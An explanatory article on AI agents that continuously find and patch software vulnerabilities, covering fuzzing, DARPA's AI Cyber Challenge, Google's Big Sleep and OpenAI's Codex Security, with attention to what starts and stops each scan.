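# Continuously running AI agents for vulnerability discovery and patching

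## What these systems are and the terms needed to describe them

Since 2024, several AI companies have built systems that search software for security flaws, propose fixes, and continue doing both as the software changes. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider crash it, read data it should protect, or take control of the machine it runs on. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI operate the best-known systems. Most of the systems are built around an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and using the results to choose its next step. Much of the public evidence concerns open-source software, whose code anyone may read and copy.

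DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, uses the term cyber reasoning system (CRS) for a program that finds and patches software flaws without human intervention during the run. The commercial services of 2026 do much of the same work, but the term only partly fits most of them because they stop at some point and wait for a person.

### One flaw, from the code to the release

A programmer writing a picture viewer might reserve memory for a 64-character caption but forget to check the caption's length. When a file has a longer caption, the program writes past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever is next to it. The C language does not prevent this. Because almost every real picture has a short caption, the mistake can go unnoticed for years.

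One way to expose the bug is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see which make it misbehave. Fuzzing a whole program at once is slow and awkward, so an engineer first writes a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs into one part of the codebase (here, the part that reads captions). The engineer also builds a test version of the program with a sanitizer, a tool that detects known kinds of errors as the program runs. Writing one byte too many often does no visible damage, but the sanitizer stops the program at the bad copy and reports where it happened.

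The input that caused the halt is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which is an input that reproducibly triggers a flaw and so shows that the flaw exists. Many papers call this a proof of concept.

A crash needs triage before anyone acts on it. Triage means deciding whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. The harness may have called the code in a way that the real program never does, or somebody may have already reported the same mistake. If the caption flaw passes triage, the finder reports it, normally in private, to a maintainer, who has authority over the project, including what enters its code. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells maintainers first and publishes the flaw only after a fix or an agreed delay, often 90 days.

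The next step is the patch, a change to the code meant to remove the flaw. For the caption, it might be one line that checks the length before copying. But suppose the program also copies captions when it makes thumbnails, and the patch doesn't check the length there. The PoV no longer causes a crash and every test passes, yet the flaw is still there. Or suppose the patch discards all captions. Both patches are semantically incorrect, meaning that they pass the automatic checks but leave the flaw in place or change what the program is supposed to do. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, saw both patterns when they had two 2026 models patch six serious real-world flaws.

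A merge happens when the maintainer accepts the change into the project's official code. Users are still exposed until the project publishes a release and they install it. Other programs may also include their own copy of the picture code. The original project is "upstream" of those programs, and their developers have to take the fix from it. Anthropic (2026) tracks its own findings through these stages on a published dashboard, and cautions that released fixes for the flaws it counts as "patched upstream" may not have reached many machines.

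Fixing the caption flaw is a finite job because it has a defined end, while keeping the picture program secure is a standing task that never ends, since new features may bring new mistakes. The corresponding kinds of search are a full scan, which covers a whole codebase, and a delta scan, which covers only a recent change and the code it affects. These scan terms come from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition for cyber reasoning systems that ran from 2023 to 2025.

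### Why different methods find different flaws

Fuzzing produces very few false alarms because every report includes an input that reproduces the failure. Its coverage is limited, however, because a fuzzer tests only the code that a harness reaches, and some codebases have far more harnesses than others. *SoK*, an analysis of the AIxCC final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), gives the number of harnesses for each codebase in the contest. The ndpi codebase, with about 136,000 lines of code, had 55 harnesses, while mongoose, with about 364,000 lines, had one.

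An automated testing tool may execute a faulty line of code without exposing the flaw, because the flaw may appear only with a rare combination of values. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that one of the company's models found in the video software FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had executed the line containing the flaw five million times without detecting it.

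Static analysis examines code without running it. A typical tool checks the source against a set of rules, such as "a copy into fixed space needs a length check". It needs no harness and can cover code that no test reaches. But it often cannot determine whether a dangerous-looking path can occur in practice, so it raises false alarms, and it misses any mistake that no rule covers. Sorting true alerts from false ones is tedious enough that the AIxCC organisers made it one of the contest's tasks.

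A language model also reads the source, but it can take account of what the code is for. Anthropic's product announcement, *Claude Security is now in public beta*, contrasts searching for known patterns with using a model to trace how data moves between files and how components interact. The list of published flaws on Anthropic's dashboard is better evidence than the announcement. It includes many memory errors that a fuzzer might have caught, but also a way to gain administrator rights on the chat server Rocket.Chat without logging in properly, and a way to forge signatures that the encryption library wolfSSL would accept. Flaws like these last two can make a program do the wrong thing without crashing, so an ordinary sanitizer would not detect them.

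Unlike a fuzzer, a model does not automatically prove that a bug it reports is real. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that purely agentic scanners often produce many false positives, which developers then spend time ruling out. Both work at Google on the rival method, and their criticism may apply less to the newest scanners. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version of an Anthropic scanner. One was invalid and 11 were genuine but duplicates. The sample excludes less severe findings, where the error rate could be quite different.

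In practice, builders combine the methods. Five of the seven AIxCC finalists used language models to search for flaws directly and also ran fuzzers. All five gave the fuzzers inputs written by the models as starting material, and three also passed the fuzzers' results back to the models.

### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to the 2026 services

This line of work began with DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, whose final took place in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven machines, none of which used a language model, spent more than eight hours attacking and defending custom-made software they had not seen before. DARPA (2016) gave the $2 million first prize to the makers of a system called Mayhem.

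OSS-Fuzz started in the same year and has probably mattered more to everyday software. It is a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and has reported tens of thousands of bugs to their maintainers. It accepts established projects that many people depend on, especially those exposed to attack over a network. The maintainers have to keep the harnesses working and, until recently, had to write all the fixes themselves. In 2023 Google showed that language models could write and improve harnesses, which extended the fuzzing to code it had not reached before.

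Other projects in the field also commonly use OSS-Fuzz now. The AIxCC organisers built every challenge in their final on its tools and harnesses, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* uses OSS-Fuzz's admission criteria.

DARPA ran AIxCC with ARPA-H, the US agency for health research. The contest replaced artificial programs with real open-source projects in C and Java, and gave entrants access to commercial language models. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. In 2024, while the contest was under way, Google introduced Big Sleep, an agent that searches code for unknown flaws. Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, which writes patches, in October 2025. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has passed some of the crashes it finds to CodeMender so that a bug report can include a fix.

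Large scanning programmes arrived in 2026. In April Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, which gave Amazon, Apple, the Linux Foundation and other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release. OpenAI's Daybreak followed in June. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes one part of Daybreak, which pairs the company's models with human security engineers to help open-source maintainers. cURL, Go and Python were among the first projects to join. Microsoft's system from the same year is called MDASH. In October Anthropic added OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans enrolled open-source projects.

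### How good the models are at finding flaws

The figure that companies quote most is the score on *CyberGym* (2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) built from 1,507 past flaws in 188 projects. In its main task, an agent receives a written description of a flaw and the code from before the fix, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The scoring program runs that input on the versions from before and after the fix to check that the agent triggered the right flaw. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models' scores rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

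Anthropic calls this "finding" vulnerabilities, which overstates the result if the figure refers to the main task, because there the agent already knows that a flaw exists and roughly what it is. *CyberGym* also has harder settings without that help. High scores have become hard to interpret as well. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by depthfirst, a company that works in the field, reports that some apparent failures come from mismatches in the benchmark's data, so a gap between 90% and 95% may reflect little difference in real ability. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 tasks that require the agent to identify the flaw, produce the input that proves it, and write the patch.

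A benchmark of this kind cannot measure what share of a codebase's *unknown* flaws a model would find, because nobody has the full list. The AIxCC organisers partly avoided this problem by planting flaws, most handmade, and counting how many the systems found. For code in daily use, only totals are available. Anthropic reported over 29,000 candidate flaws from six months of scanning, of which people had managed to review about 6,000.

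In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single autonomous run on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The run validated 948 flaws, each of which could let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine, and generated patches for them. Finding flaws no longer seems to be what limits this work.

### Compute, authority and time

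Constraints other than skill, most clearly compute, are now the main limits on these systems. Compute includes both machine time, which fuzzing consumes, and language model fees. Each AIxCC finalist had $85,000 for machine time and $50,000 for model fees. OpenAI's Linux run cost $1.2 million in model fees, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. That is cheap for a serious kernel flaw but far more than a volunteer project could pay. Kilian and Ingram write that continuously scanning large codebases with the strongest models costs too much for most projects to do on their own. These projects therefore depend on whoever pays, and how often OSS Scanner repeats its scans depends on demand and how widely people use the software.

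Authority means what a system may do to code without asking anyone. The machines of 2016 deployed their own patches during the contest with no human involved, but they were patching toy software that nobody outside the contest depended on. The AIxCC systems worked on copies of real projects and sent their patches to a scoring program. Now that the code is live, a person usually decides what to change. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the page for a paid scanning product, promises customers that "nothing ships without your approval". OSS Scanner sends its reports without human review, but it leaves the maintainers to check the findings and decide what to fix.

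These systems also differ in how long they run. The AIxCC final lasted around 143 hours. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after several hundred open-source projects, ran full scans of 230 repositories in a three-day window in August 2026. Claude Security runs on a schedule that the customer sets. OSS-Fuzz comes closest to running nonstop, which is affordable because fuzzing costs little compared with running a frontier model. For most of the newer services, "continuous" means a series of finite jobs that serve a standing task.

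## What starts a run and what ends it

Services break the work into finite jobs because a search for flaws has no natural end. If a fuzzer runs for a week without a crash, the code may be sound, or the fuzzer may not have hit on the right input yet. A language model that reads every file and reports nothing may also have missed a flaw. When fixing a crash, an agent can stop once it has rebuilt the patched program, run it on the PoV again and confirm that the sanitizer no longer stops it, although a bad patch can pass this check too.

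A search can stop on finding everything only if someone already knows what there is to find. After the AIxCC final, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer against the contest's 63 known flaws for six hours or until it had found all the expected ones. No system could have used the second stopping rule during the contest. Eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw, and the organisers included them in case the systems found something new. Across the final, the systems found 25 previously unknown flaws.

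The start and end of a search have to come from outside it. An event or schedule starts it, and a deadline or budget usually ends it. *Run a Codex Security scan*, OpenAI's guide to its code-scanning product, describes a standard scan as one pass through five phases. The agent models the threats to the project, looks for candidate flaws, tests them, works out whether an attacker could reach them, and writes a report. When a person reads the report and accepts a finding, fixing it becomes a separate job that produces a single patch. OpenAI advises against asking for fixes to every finding in one task.

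### Releases, merges and alerts

The AIxCC organisers ran their contest through GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, and used its automatic notifications of ordinary project events to start the jobs. A tagged release, a version that the maintainers have marked for publication, started a full scan, and a merged change started a delta scan. The final had 16 scored full scans and 32 scored delta scans.

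Starting from a change makes the search much narrower. In the delta scans with planted flaws, the change was between 163 and 1,407 lines long, in codebases of up to 4.9 million lines. The finalists found 22 flaws that the ordinary fuzzer could not, and 15 of those were in delta scans, although delta scans held slightly under half of all the known flaws. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the hint about where to look. But some merges are large. In the delta challenges with no planted flaw, the changes ranged from about 3,200 lines to over a million, and at the top of that range a delta scan is effectively a full scan.

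An alert from a static-analysis tool could also start work. The organisers sent out 13 alerts during the challenges, eight true and five false, and asked the systems to judge each one. A true alert was much easier to close than a false one, because a system that had a PoV for the same place in the code could answer "correct" and move on. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain relied mainly on such matches, which left them unable to reject the false alerts, because failing to trigger a flaw does not prove that it is absent. Theori's system instead answered "incorrect" when it had no match and changed the answer if evidence turned up later.

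### Aardvark and Codex Security

OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, can start a job for every commit (a saved set of changes to the code). OpenAI announced it in October 2025 as Aardvark, an agent running on GPT-5, and renamed it in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, when a customer connects a repository, the agent first analyses all of it and writes a threat model, which describes the project's security goals and design. It then scans the repository's history for existing flaws. After that, it checks each new commit against the threat model and the rest of the code by reading code and running tests, without fuzzing.

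The history scan also needs a boundary. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* has the customer choose a "history window", and the agent works backwards through it from the newest commits. OpenAI estimates that this takes a few hours, and longer for large repositories. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Codex Security to help developers fix software vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the initial study of a repository could take up to several days. The agent reads the whole repository for its threat model, but its commit-by-commit search covers only the window, so a short window could easily exclude a flaw as old as the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg. By October 2026, OpenAI's help page for Codex Security offered full-repository scans alongside commit scans, which should catch some of the flaws that fall outside the window.

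Most commit scans end without a serious finding. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that 30 days of the trial covered more than 1.2 million commits and produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones, or about one critical finding for every 1,500 commits. Nobody knows how many of the other scans missed a serious flaw. OpenAI reports that Aardvark identified 92% of the flaws in a set of test repositories, but OpenAI already knew about those flaws or had introduced them itself.

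A run can start before a commit exists. OpenAI publishes a command-line version of the scanner, and Socket's *@openai/codex-security* reproduces its instructions. A programmer can install a hook, a small script that scans pending changes at each attempt to commit them. The hook blocks the commit if the scan finds a high-severity flaw or if the scan itself fails. Teams can also run the tool in their automated build checks. *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path* reports that OpenAI recommends treating the results of those checks as advice at first.

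### Crashes, tips and schedules

Unlike these other triggers, a crash found by OSS-Fuzz comes with a test for when the work is done. OSS-Fuzz does the open-ended searching before it passes the crash to CodeMender, which then has to write a patch that stops that crash without breaking anything else.

A tip about attackers' plans can also start a search. Google reported in 2025 that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database library, after a lead from the company's threat-intelligence staff. Such a tip narrows the search to one project, much as a commit narrows it to one change.

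Other runs start because enough time has passed. Claude Security, for example, runs scheduled scans, which Anthropic contrasts with reviews that wait for a release. OSS Scanner also repeats its scans, and Pogorelec reports that the repeat scans look for both new flaws and ones that earlier scans missed.

The better argument for rescanning is that it can find flaws that earlier scans missed. Two scans of the same code can produce different findings, but a system that only reacts to commits is unlikely to rescan unchanged code. OpenAI's *Run a deep security scan* recommends a slower type of scan partly to reduce this variability. A newer model may also find a flaw that an older one missed.

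The jobs form a standing task only if something carries over from one to the next. Codex Security keeps its threat model between scans and can refine it using a user's corrections to the severity of findings. The command-line version also keeps a history of findings. It marks whether the latest scan confirmed each open one, which is useful because a flaw that a scan no longer reports may still be in the code.

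OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a larger setup of this kind, the Defense Factory, which OpenAI is building for its own systems. It grew out of a one-off sprint in which more than 250 people worked across over 100 service areas. Agents now list the company's systems, search them, test the findings, identify an owner for each finding and prepare fixes. A new finding automatically starts an investigation. Each run gets a fresh computing environment, which the system discards afterwards. The system keeps the inventory, ownership records and evidence from past investigations, so later passes can concentrate on changes and unresolved risks.

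OpenAI gives this loop no end condition, which is reasonable for a standing task. The individual jobs do have one. A fix stays open until someone has deployed it and a fresh test has confirmed that it works.

### Deadlines in the AIxCC final

AIxCC had the simplest stopping rule. A full scan ended after 12 hours and a delta scan after six, regardless of what the system had found. Submissions were worth less the later they arrived, so all seven teams submitted each PoV as soon as they had it.

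Patches were more complicated, because three of the teams also wrote patches for suspected flaws that they had not managed to trigger. Such a patch can fix a mistake that is easy to see but hard to reach with a test input. The trouble is that without a PoV there is no crash to test the patch against, and wrong patches lowered a team's score. These teams therefore held the patches back:

- Theori waited at least 45 minutes, and also took into account how well its PoV-backed patches had done.
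- Fuzzing Brain waited until half the window had gone, which meant six hours in a full scan and three in a delta scan.
- Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

Waiting also left time to find a PoV. When Theori's system found one, it linked the PoV to the earlier patch.

The teams also needed rules for when to stop each patch attempt. Team Atlanta ran eight different patching agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed the checks. It spent at most 30 minutes on any one flaw. Shellphish collected and ranked all the candidates, then held its submissions for at least an hour so it could cover the known PoVs with as few patches as possible.

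### The Wireshark timeout

Team Atlanta's system had to handle dozens of challenges at once, and a 30-minute limit stopped any single flaw from holding up the rest. The limit was too short for one flaw in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic.

The evidence comes from a test that Zhang and colleagues ran after the contest. They gave a simple patching agent, MultiRetrieval, a PoV and the sanitizer's output for each known flaw, and let it decide how many attempts to make. It produced a patch for the Wireshark flaw. MultiRetrieval was also one of the eight agents in Team Atlanta's system, so the system had an agent that could produce one. In the contest, however, building Wireshark took up most of the 30 minutes, and the agents ran out of time before finishing a patch.

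Some rough arithmetic shows how this can happen. An agent has to rebuild the program to test each attempted patch. The slowest build in the contest took 492 seconds, for a challenge based on Wireshark, which has about 4.9 million lines of code. Three such builds take almost 25 minutes, which leaves just over five minutes for reading the code, writing the patches and running the tests. The fastest build, for a mongoose challenge, took 16 seconds, so three would take less than a minute. The real figures for the failed patch were probably somewhat different, because the flaw came from a different Wireshark challenge and Team Atlanta's system reused parts of earlier builds to save time.

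The cap may still have been a good choice overall, since Team Atlanta won the final and more time for Wireshark would have meant less for something else. But the cap makes the contest results harder to interpret. The Wireshark flaw was one of nine that no finalist patched in the contest but a basic agent could patch in the later tests. The main obstacle for the Wireshark flaw was a slow build, but someone who looked only at the contest results might conclude that all nine flaws were too hard for the systems.

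### Limits in the newer services

OpenAI has published detailed stopping rules for the deep scans in its command-line tool. A deep scan repeats the search many times, with several agents working in parallel, and can stop after a set number of consecutive runs that find nothing new. This stopping rule is about as close as a search can get to a success condition. OpenAI's sample settings use three or four runs.

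Several empty runs in a row can be weak evidence that no flaws remain. If each run independently has a 10% chance of catching a particular flaw, the chance that four runs all miss it is about 66% (0.9⁴). Stopping after several empty runs therefore works well for flaws that the model usually notices and poorly for those it rarely notices. If the model cannot recognise a certain kind of mistake at all, more runs with the same model will not help.

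Other limits apply if new findings keep coming. The user can set a maximum number of runs, a time limit and a spending limit. The time limit is 96 hours unless the user chooses a shorter one. When it expires, the tool drops the unfinished work and reports what the completed runs found. The spending limit is based on estimated cost, and OpenAI's *Codex Security TypeScript SDK* warns that the bill can go slightly over it because requests already under way are allowed to finish. The tool labels each result's coverage as complete, partial or unknown. OpenAI tells users to check this label before they treat a time-limited scan as evidence of full coverage.

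The hosted version of Codex Security charges by the amount of text the model processes and pauses scanning when there is no money to pay for it. A customer who relies on it to check every commit could then be adding unscanned code.

For several other systems, public accounts explain what starts a job but not what ends it. OpenAI describes Aardvark as "running continuously" and gives no limit for the work on a single commit. Kilian and Ingram give no limit on time or compute for a CodeMender job. Pogorelec writes that projects can pause OSS Scanner's reports or opt out, but gives no limit for an individual scan.

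Maintainers who don't know these limits will find it hard to interpret a disappointing result. CodeMender's patches arrive with OSS-Fuzz bug reports "when available", so a maintainer who gets a report without a patch cannot tell whether the flaw was too difficult for the agent or the agent ran out of time, as Team Atlanta's agent did on Wireshark. Similarly, a short list of findings from OSS Scanner could come from a long search of sound code or a brief search of bad code.

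## How the agents search for flaws

An agent can closely study only a small part of a large codebase in one run, so it must choose where to look. It must also distinguish real flaws from plausible guesses. Google has published work on both problems since 2024, beginning with the project that became Big Sleep.

### Project Naptime

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. In mid-2023 its researchers started building a system that would let a language model work roughly as they do. Glazunov and Brand (2024) described the system, which the team called Project Naptime because they hoped to take naps while it did their jobs. The agent had four tools:

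- The code browser shows the source of a function or variable and lists the places that refer to it.
- The Python tool runs small scripts for exact calculations and for building complicated inputs.
- The debugger runs the target program, built with a sanitizer, and can pause it at a chosen line so that the agent can inspect values.
- The reporter ends the attempt. If the agent reports success, a separate controller checks whether the program really crashed. The agent can also give up.

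Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would consider several theories within one attempt, but this turned out to be very inefficient. They instead ran many independent attempts and had the controller pick the successful ones. This works only when checking is automatic, since otherwise a person would have to read every failed attempt.

They tested Naptime on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's benchmark. Meta had given each model a source file and asked for an immediate answer, with no tools and no room to reason. On the buffer overflow tests, where the model has to write past the end of reserved memory, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 in Meta's paper and 1.00 with Naptime. Some of that gain came from allowing more attempts, but with one attempt each, the score still rose from 0.02 under Meta's method to 0.71 with Naptime, so the tools and the room to reason account for most of the gain.

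In the second set of tests, on more complicated memory errors, the best score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. This result should be treated with more caution because many of the test programs had an unintended and much easier way to crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed this easier crash, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts fell to 0.55, compared with 0.32 without Naptime.

Every program in the benchmark also contained a flaw, and a short one-file program has few places to look for one. Glazunov and Brand acknowledge that finding the right place to look is a large part of real security research.

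### Variant analysis and the first SQLite flaw

Their answer was variant analysis, which starts from a known, fixed flaw and looks for similar ones. In the picture viewer described earlier, it would start from the patch that checks a caption's length and look for other code that copies captions, which could lead to the unchecked copy in the thumbnail code. Attackers already did this by hand, and Google Project Zero reports that they kept finding usable variants of patched flaws. The method also suits language models, because the agent begins with a concrete theory about what is wrong.

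Naptime became Big Sleep in 2024, when Google DeepMind joined the work. For the first large test on real software, the team chose SQLite, partly because Team Atlanta had found a less serious bug in it during AIxCC. They collected recent commits, removed the trivial ones by hand, and gave the agent the description and changes for each of the rest. They asked it to search the current code for related problems. This was looser than strict variant analysis, since the commits were not necessarily security fixes.

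The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model and started from a large commit about how SQLite plans certain queries. The agent suspected that the code was mishandling query conditions and tried to run a test that came with the commit. The test failed because the build lacked an optional component it needed. The agent searched the source for a built-in substitute, rewrote the test to use it, and eventually crashed the program.

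The crash came from a slightly different bug than the one the agent had been investigating. SQLite normally numbers a table's columns from zero upwards, but it uses −1 to mean the row's own identifier. One function used this number as an array index without handling −1. In a release build, the program would then write just before the start of the array, corrupting memory in a way an attacker could probably exploit. The agent's explanation was vague before the crash and accurate afterwards, so running the program seems to have helped it understand the flaw as well as prove it existed.

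Google reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

### Why fuzzing had missed it

OSS-Fuzz was already fuzzing SQLite, but its harness did not include the extension that contained the faulty function. Another harness had an older version of the function, without the bug. A third setup, in a separate repository, covered the right program, but few people seem to have used it.

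Better harnesses might not have been enough. Google Project Zero checked that the starting inputs contained the relevant keywords, then fuzzed the right program for 150 CPU-hours and did not find the flaw. The fuzzer, AFL, makes small changes to its inputs and keeps the ones that reach new code. Reaching new code was a poor guide here because an ordinary query can reach the function without doing any harm, so reaching it does not mean the fuzzer is close to a crash.

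AFL is also a weak baseline for this kind of program, because most random changes to a database query make it invalid. The Big Sleep team thought at the time that a fuzzer built for the target would probably find flaws at least as well as their agent. They did not publish how many commits or attempts it took to find this flaw, so the result shows that the method can work, but not how often.

### The SQLite flaw of July 2025

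Big Sleep found the second SQLite flaw, which Google announced in July 2025, after a tip about attackers' plans. It is listed in a public catalogue of flaws as CVE-2025-6965 and has a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. Techzine describes it as an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. A malicious query could use it to make SQLite read outside an array.

A Google spokesperson told The Record that the company's threat-intelligence group had found signs of attackers preparing to use an unknown flaw, but could not identify it (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw.

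Joyce (2025), in *Our Big Sleep agent makes a big leap, and other AI news*, adds that a person would have had to go through two versions of the source code to locate the flaw. The search may therefore have resembled a delta scan, with people supplying the clues. The agent would have had a far easier job if those clues pointed to one feature of SQLite than if they pointed only to SQLite as a whole.

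Google declined to describe the clues or name the attackers. Joyce, who runs Google's threat-intelligence group, believes this was the first time an AI agent directly stopped an attempt to exploit a flaw. The flaw is public, but outsiders cannot check how close the attackers were to using it.

### Big Sleep in 2026

Google first published a count for Big Sleep in August 2025, reporting 20 flaws in open-source software. It does not seem to have published a newer total, although Joyce mentions a public tracker that lists the flaws Google has disclosed.

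The team that secures Google's Chrome browser reports in *Stronger with every update* (2026) that Big Sleep and CodeMender run every 24 hours across all changes to Chrome's code. In May 2026 they stopped more than 20 flaws, at least one of them critical, from reaching users. Google gives a single figure for the two tools, so Big Sleep's share is unknown.

Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* (2026) describes Big Sleep as "a fully automated pipeline" for V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. V8's developers made this possible by adding testing modes that help separate crashes in the shipping product from crashes in experimental features, so the agent can check its own findings and report only real bugs. Google does not explain how much of Big Sleep's work still needs a person in other parts of Chrome, where such checks may not exist.

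Chrome's security team also built a separate search system in early 2026, using Gemini and other models. Its agents read source code without running it. They draw on a knowledge base of Chrome's past flaws and its whole history of changes, which provides material for variant analysis. Developers add notes on which parts of the program should not trust which others, and a second agent uses the notes to criticise the first agent's findings. One early discovery was a flaw more than 13 years old that let a compromised part of the browser make the rest read files on the user's computer.

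The agent has to look beyond the changed lines and consider how a change affects the surrounding program, because safe code can become dangerous after a small, unrelated change elsewhere. Google also continues to use fuzzers, which it finds especially good at exposing bugs that depend on an unlikely combination of operations or on distant parts of the code.

Google has not published which model Big Sleep now uses, how much compute a daily run takes, or how many suspected flaws the agent discards. It is also unclear whether variant analysis still guides the search. The AIxCC systems are much better documented because DARPA required the finalists to release their code.

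### Fuzzing with help from models

The AIxCC finalists had two main ways of producing PoVs. All seven used the first, fuzzing. A fuzzer's progress depends heavily on its seeds, the inputs it starts from. If the picture viewer rejects any file without a valid header, a fuzzer that starts from random bytes may spend hours failing that check. Five teams therefore collected seeds from public databases before the contest and matched them to harnesses as the challenges arrived.

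Six teams also had language models write seeds. At the start of a challenge, a model could read the harness and work out what kind of input it took. Some systems called a model again when the fuzzer got stuck, for example at a condition that no input had satisfied, and the model would try to write an input that satisfied it. Zhang and colleagues found that all six teams had the models write Python scripts that generated the inputs, rather than the inputs themselves. A script can calculate a length or checksum exactly, which is also a good reason to give an agent like Naptime a Python tool.

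Team Atlanta, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug, which had strong university backgrounds, did more work on the fuzzers themselves. Two of them used directed fuzzing, which steers the search towards a chosen place in the code. Team Atlanta also used concolic execution, which runs the program on a real input and records each condition the input meets as an equation. Changing the equations and solving them gives an input that takes a different path through the program.

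### Models that write the PoV themselves

The second approach usually begins with language models and static-analysis tools listing places in the code that might contain a flaw. The system filters out the weak candidates. An agent then tries to write an input that triggers each remaining suspected flaw, using tools to read the code and see what happens when it runs. Naptime's agent worked in a similar way but without the separate stage for choosing targets.

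Some teams split the last step between two agents. One finds an input that reaches the suspicious code, and the other changes that input until something goes wrong. The method suits Java, where many flaws come from passing untrusted data to a function that opens files or runs commands. A system can list those functions and work backwards to find inputs that reach them.

The two approaches help each other because a failed attempt by one can be a useful starting point for the other. Suppose a model looks for an overflow in the picture viewer's caption code and writes a valid picture file whose caption is a few characters too short to cause one. The file still passes every format check, so a fuzzer that receives it as a seed might only need to lengthen the caption. Conversely, a fuzzer might reach a dangerous Java function with a harmless file name, and an agent could then work out which name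 would do damage. Fuzzers can also show the agents which parts of the code no input has reached.

### Three designs

Team Atlanta combined as many methods as it could. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes three search modules, one for C, one for Java and one, called Multilang, for both. The C module ran three standard fuzzers side by side because each works better on some programs than on others. A central service collected the inputs they produced, dropped those that added nothing, and sent the rest back to all the fuzzers. This approach required more building. The C module supported seven ways of building each project, and the team had to spread the builds across many machines so that fuzzing could start promptly.

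Multilang, which combined fuzzing with six methods of generating inputs, produced 84 of the 118 PoVs that passed the contest's automatic check. The C module produced 18 and the Java module 15, while the source of one is unknown. On the C projects, Multilang produced 76 and the C module 18, although the two modules had about equal machine time for fuzzing. The C module also produced 68 duplicates, so it may often have found flaws that the system had already found. These figures come from incomplete logs and count PoVs, several of which can trigger the same flaw.

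The security company Trail of Bits gave language models a much narrower role in its system, Buttercup. Its engineers broke the work into fixed steps and used models only where ordinary tools fell short. According to Trail of Bits (2025), Buttercup adds test cases written by models to two existing fuzzers, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java. Program-analysis tools help supply the relevant code. The agent that writes PoVs judges what looks promising, without a separate stage for listing candidates.

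The team avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it considered cheaper ones good enough for small, well-defined problems. But by Kim and colleagues' count, Buttercup sent its models 12.8 billion tokens (short pieces of text) during the final, about three times as many as Team Atlanta's system did. These totals cover patching as well as searching.

Theori, also a security company, relied most on agents. Its system, RoboDuck, organised its work around a list of suspected bugs. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) reports that static-analysis tools such as Infer produced thousands of candidates, which language models then had to sort. The models also searched the source code directly. cr0nu3's *Roboduck LLM Fuzzer Review, How the Theori Team Builds Effective AI Agents* describes one mode that gives a model only a single function and another that gives it several related files. The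 first keeps the task small, but only the second can reveal a mistake that depends on how functions interact.

RoboDuck could sort this many candidates by the probability a model gave to each possible answer, which takes far less text than a written argument. For a delta scan, it ran two agents in parallel: one read the whole change, and the other ignored files that the compiler did not use.

Theori (2025) describes RoboDuck as the only system in the contest with a complete process for producing PoVs without fuzzing or similar techniques, although RoboDuck also ran fuzzers. Its difference from Buttercup is partly one of degree, since Theori also made its agents follow set procedures to keep them from straying off task.

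The contest scores give some evidence about which designs suit which languages. Theori and Fuzzing Brain, which both relied heavily on models, scored highest for PoVs in Java, with 31.6 and 29.7 points, while Team Atlanta scored 27.0. In C, Team Atlanta scored 52.6 and 42-b3yond-6ug, whose search was based on fuzzing, scored 49.1, but Theori scored only 22.7.

The Java comparison is the more useful of the two because the organisers released almost all the Java challenges early, while most systems were still working. Theori's system stopped partway through the final and missed many of the C challenges. However, Team Atlanta's system was unavailable for all the challenges based on poi, a Java library for office documents, and would probably have scored higher otherwise. PoV points also depended on speed, so they do not measure searching skill alone.

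### What plain fuzzing could find

Zhang and colleagues later tested an ordinary fuzzer, which gives a better idea of what the language models added. They ran it on each harness that could reach a planted flaw, with 16 processor cores per harness, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs triggered it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Together, the contestants found 22 of the other 29.

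| Language | Planted flaws | Found by plain fuzzing | Found only by contestants | Found by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

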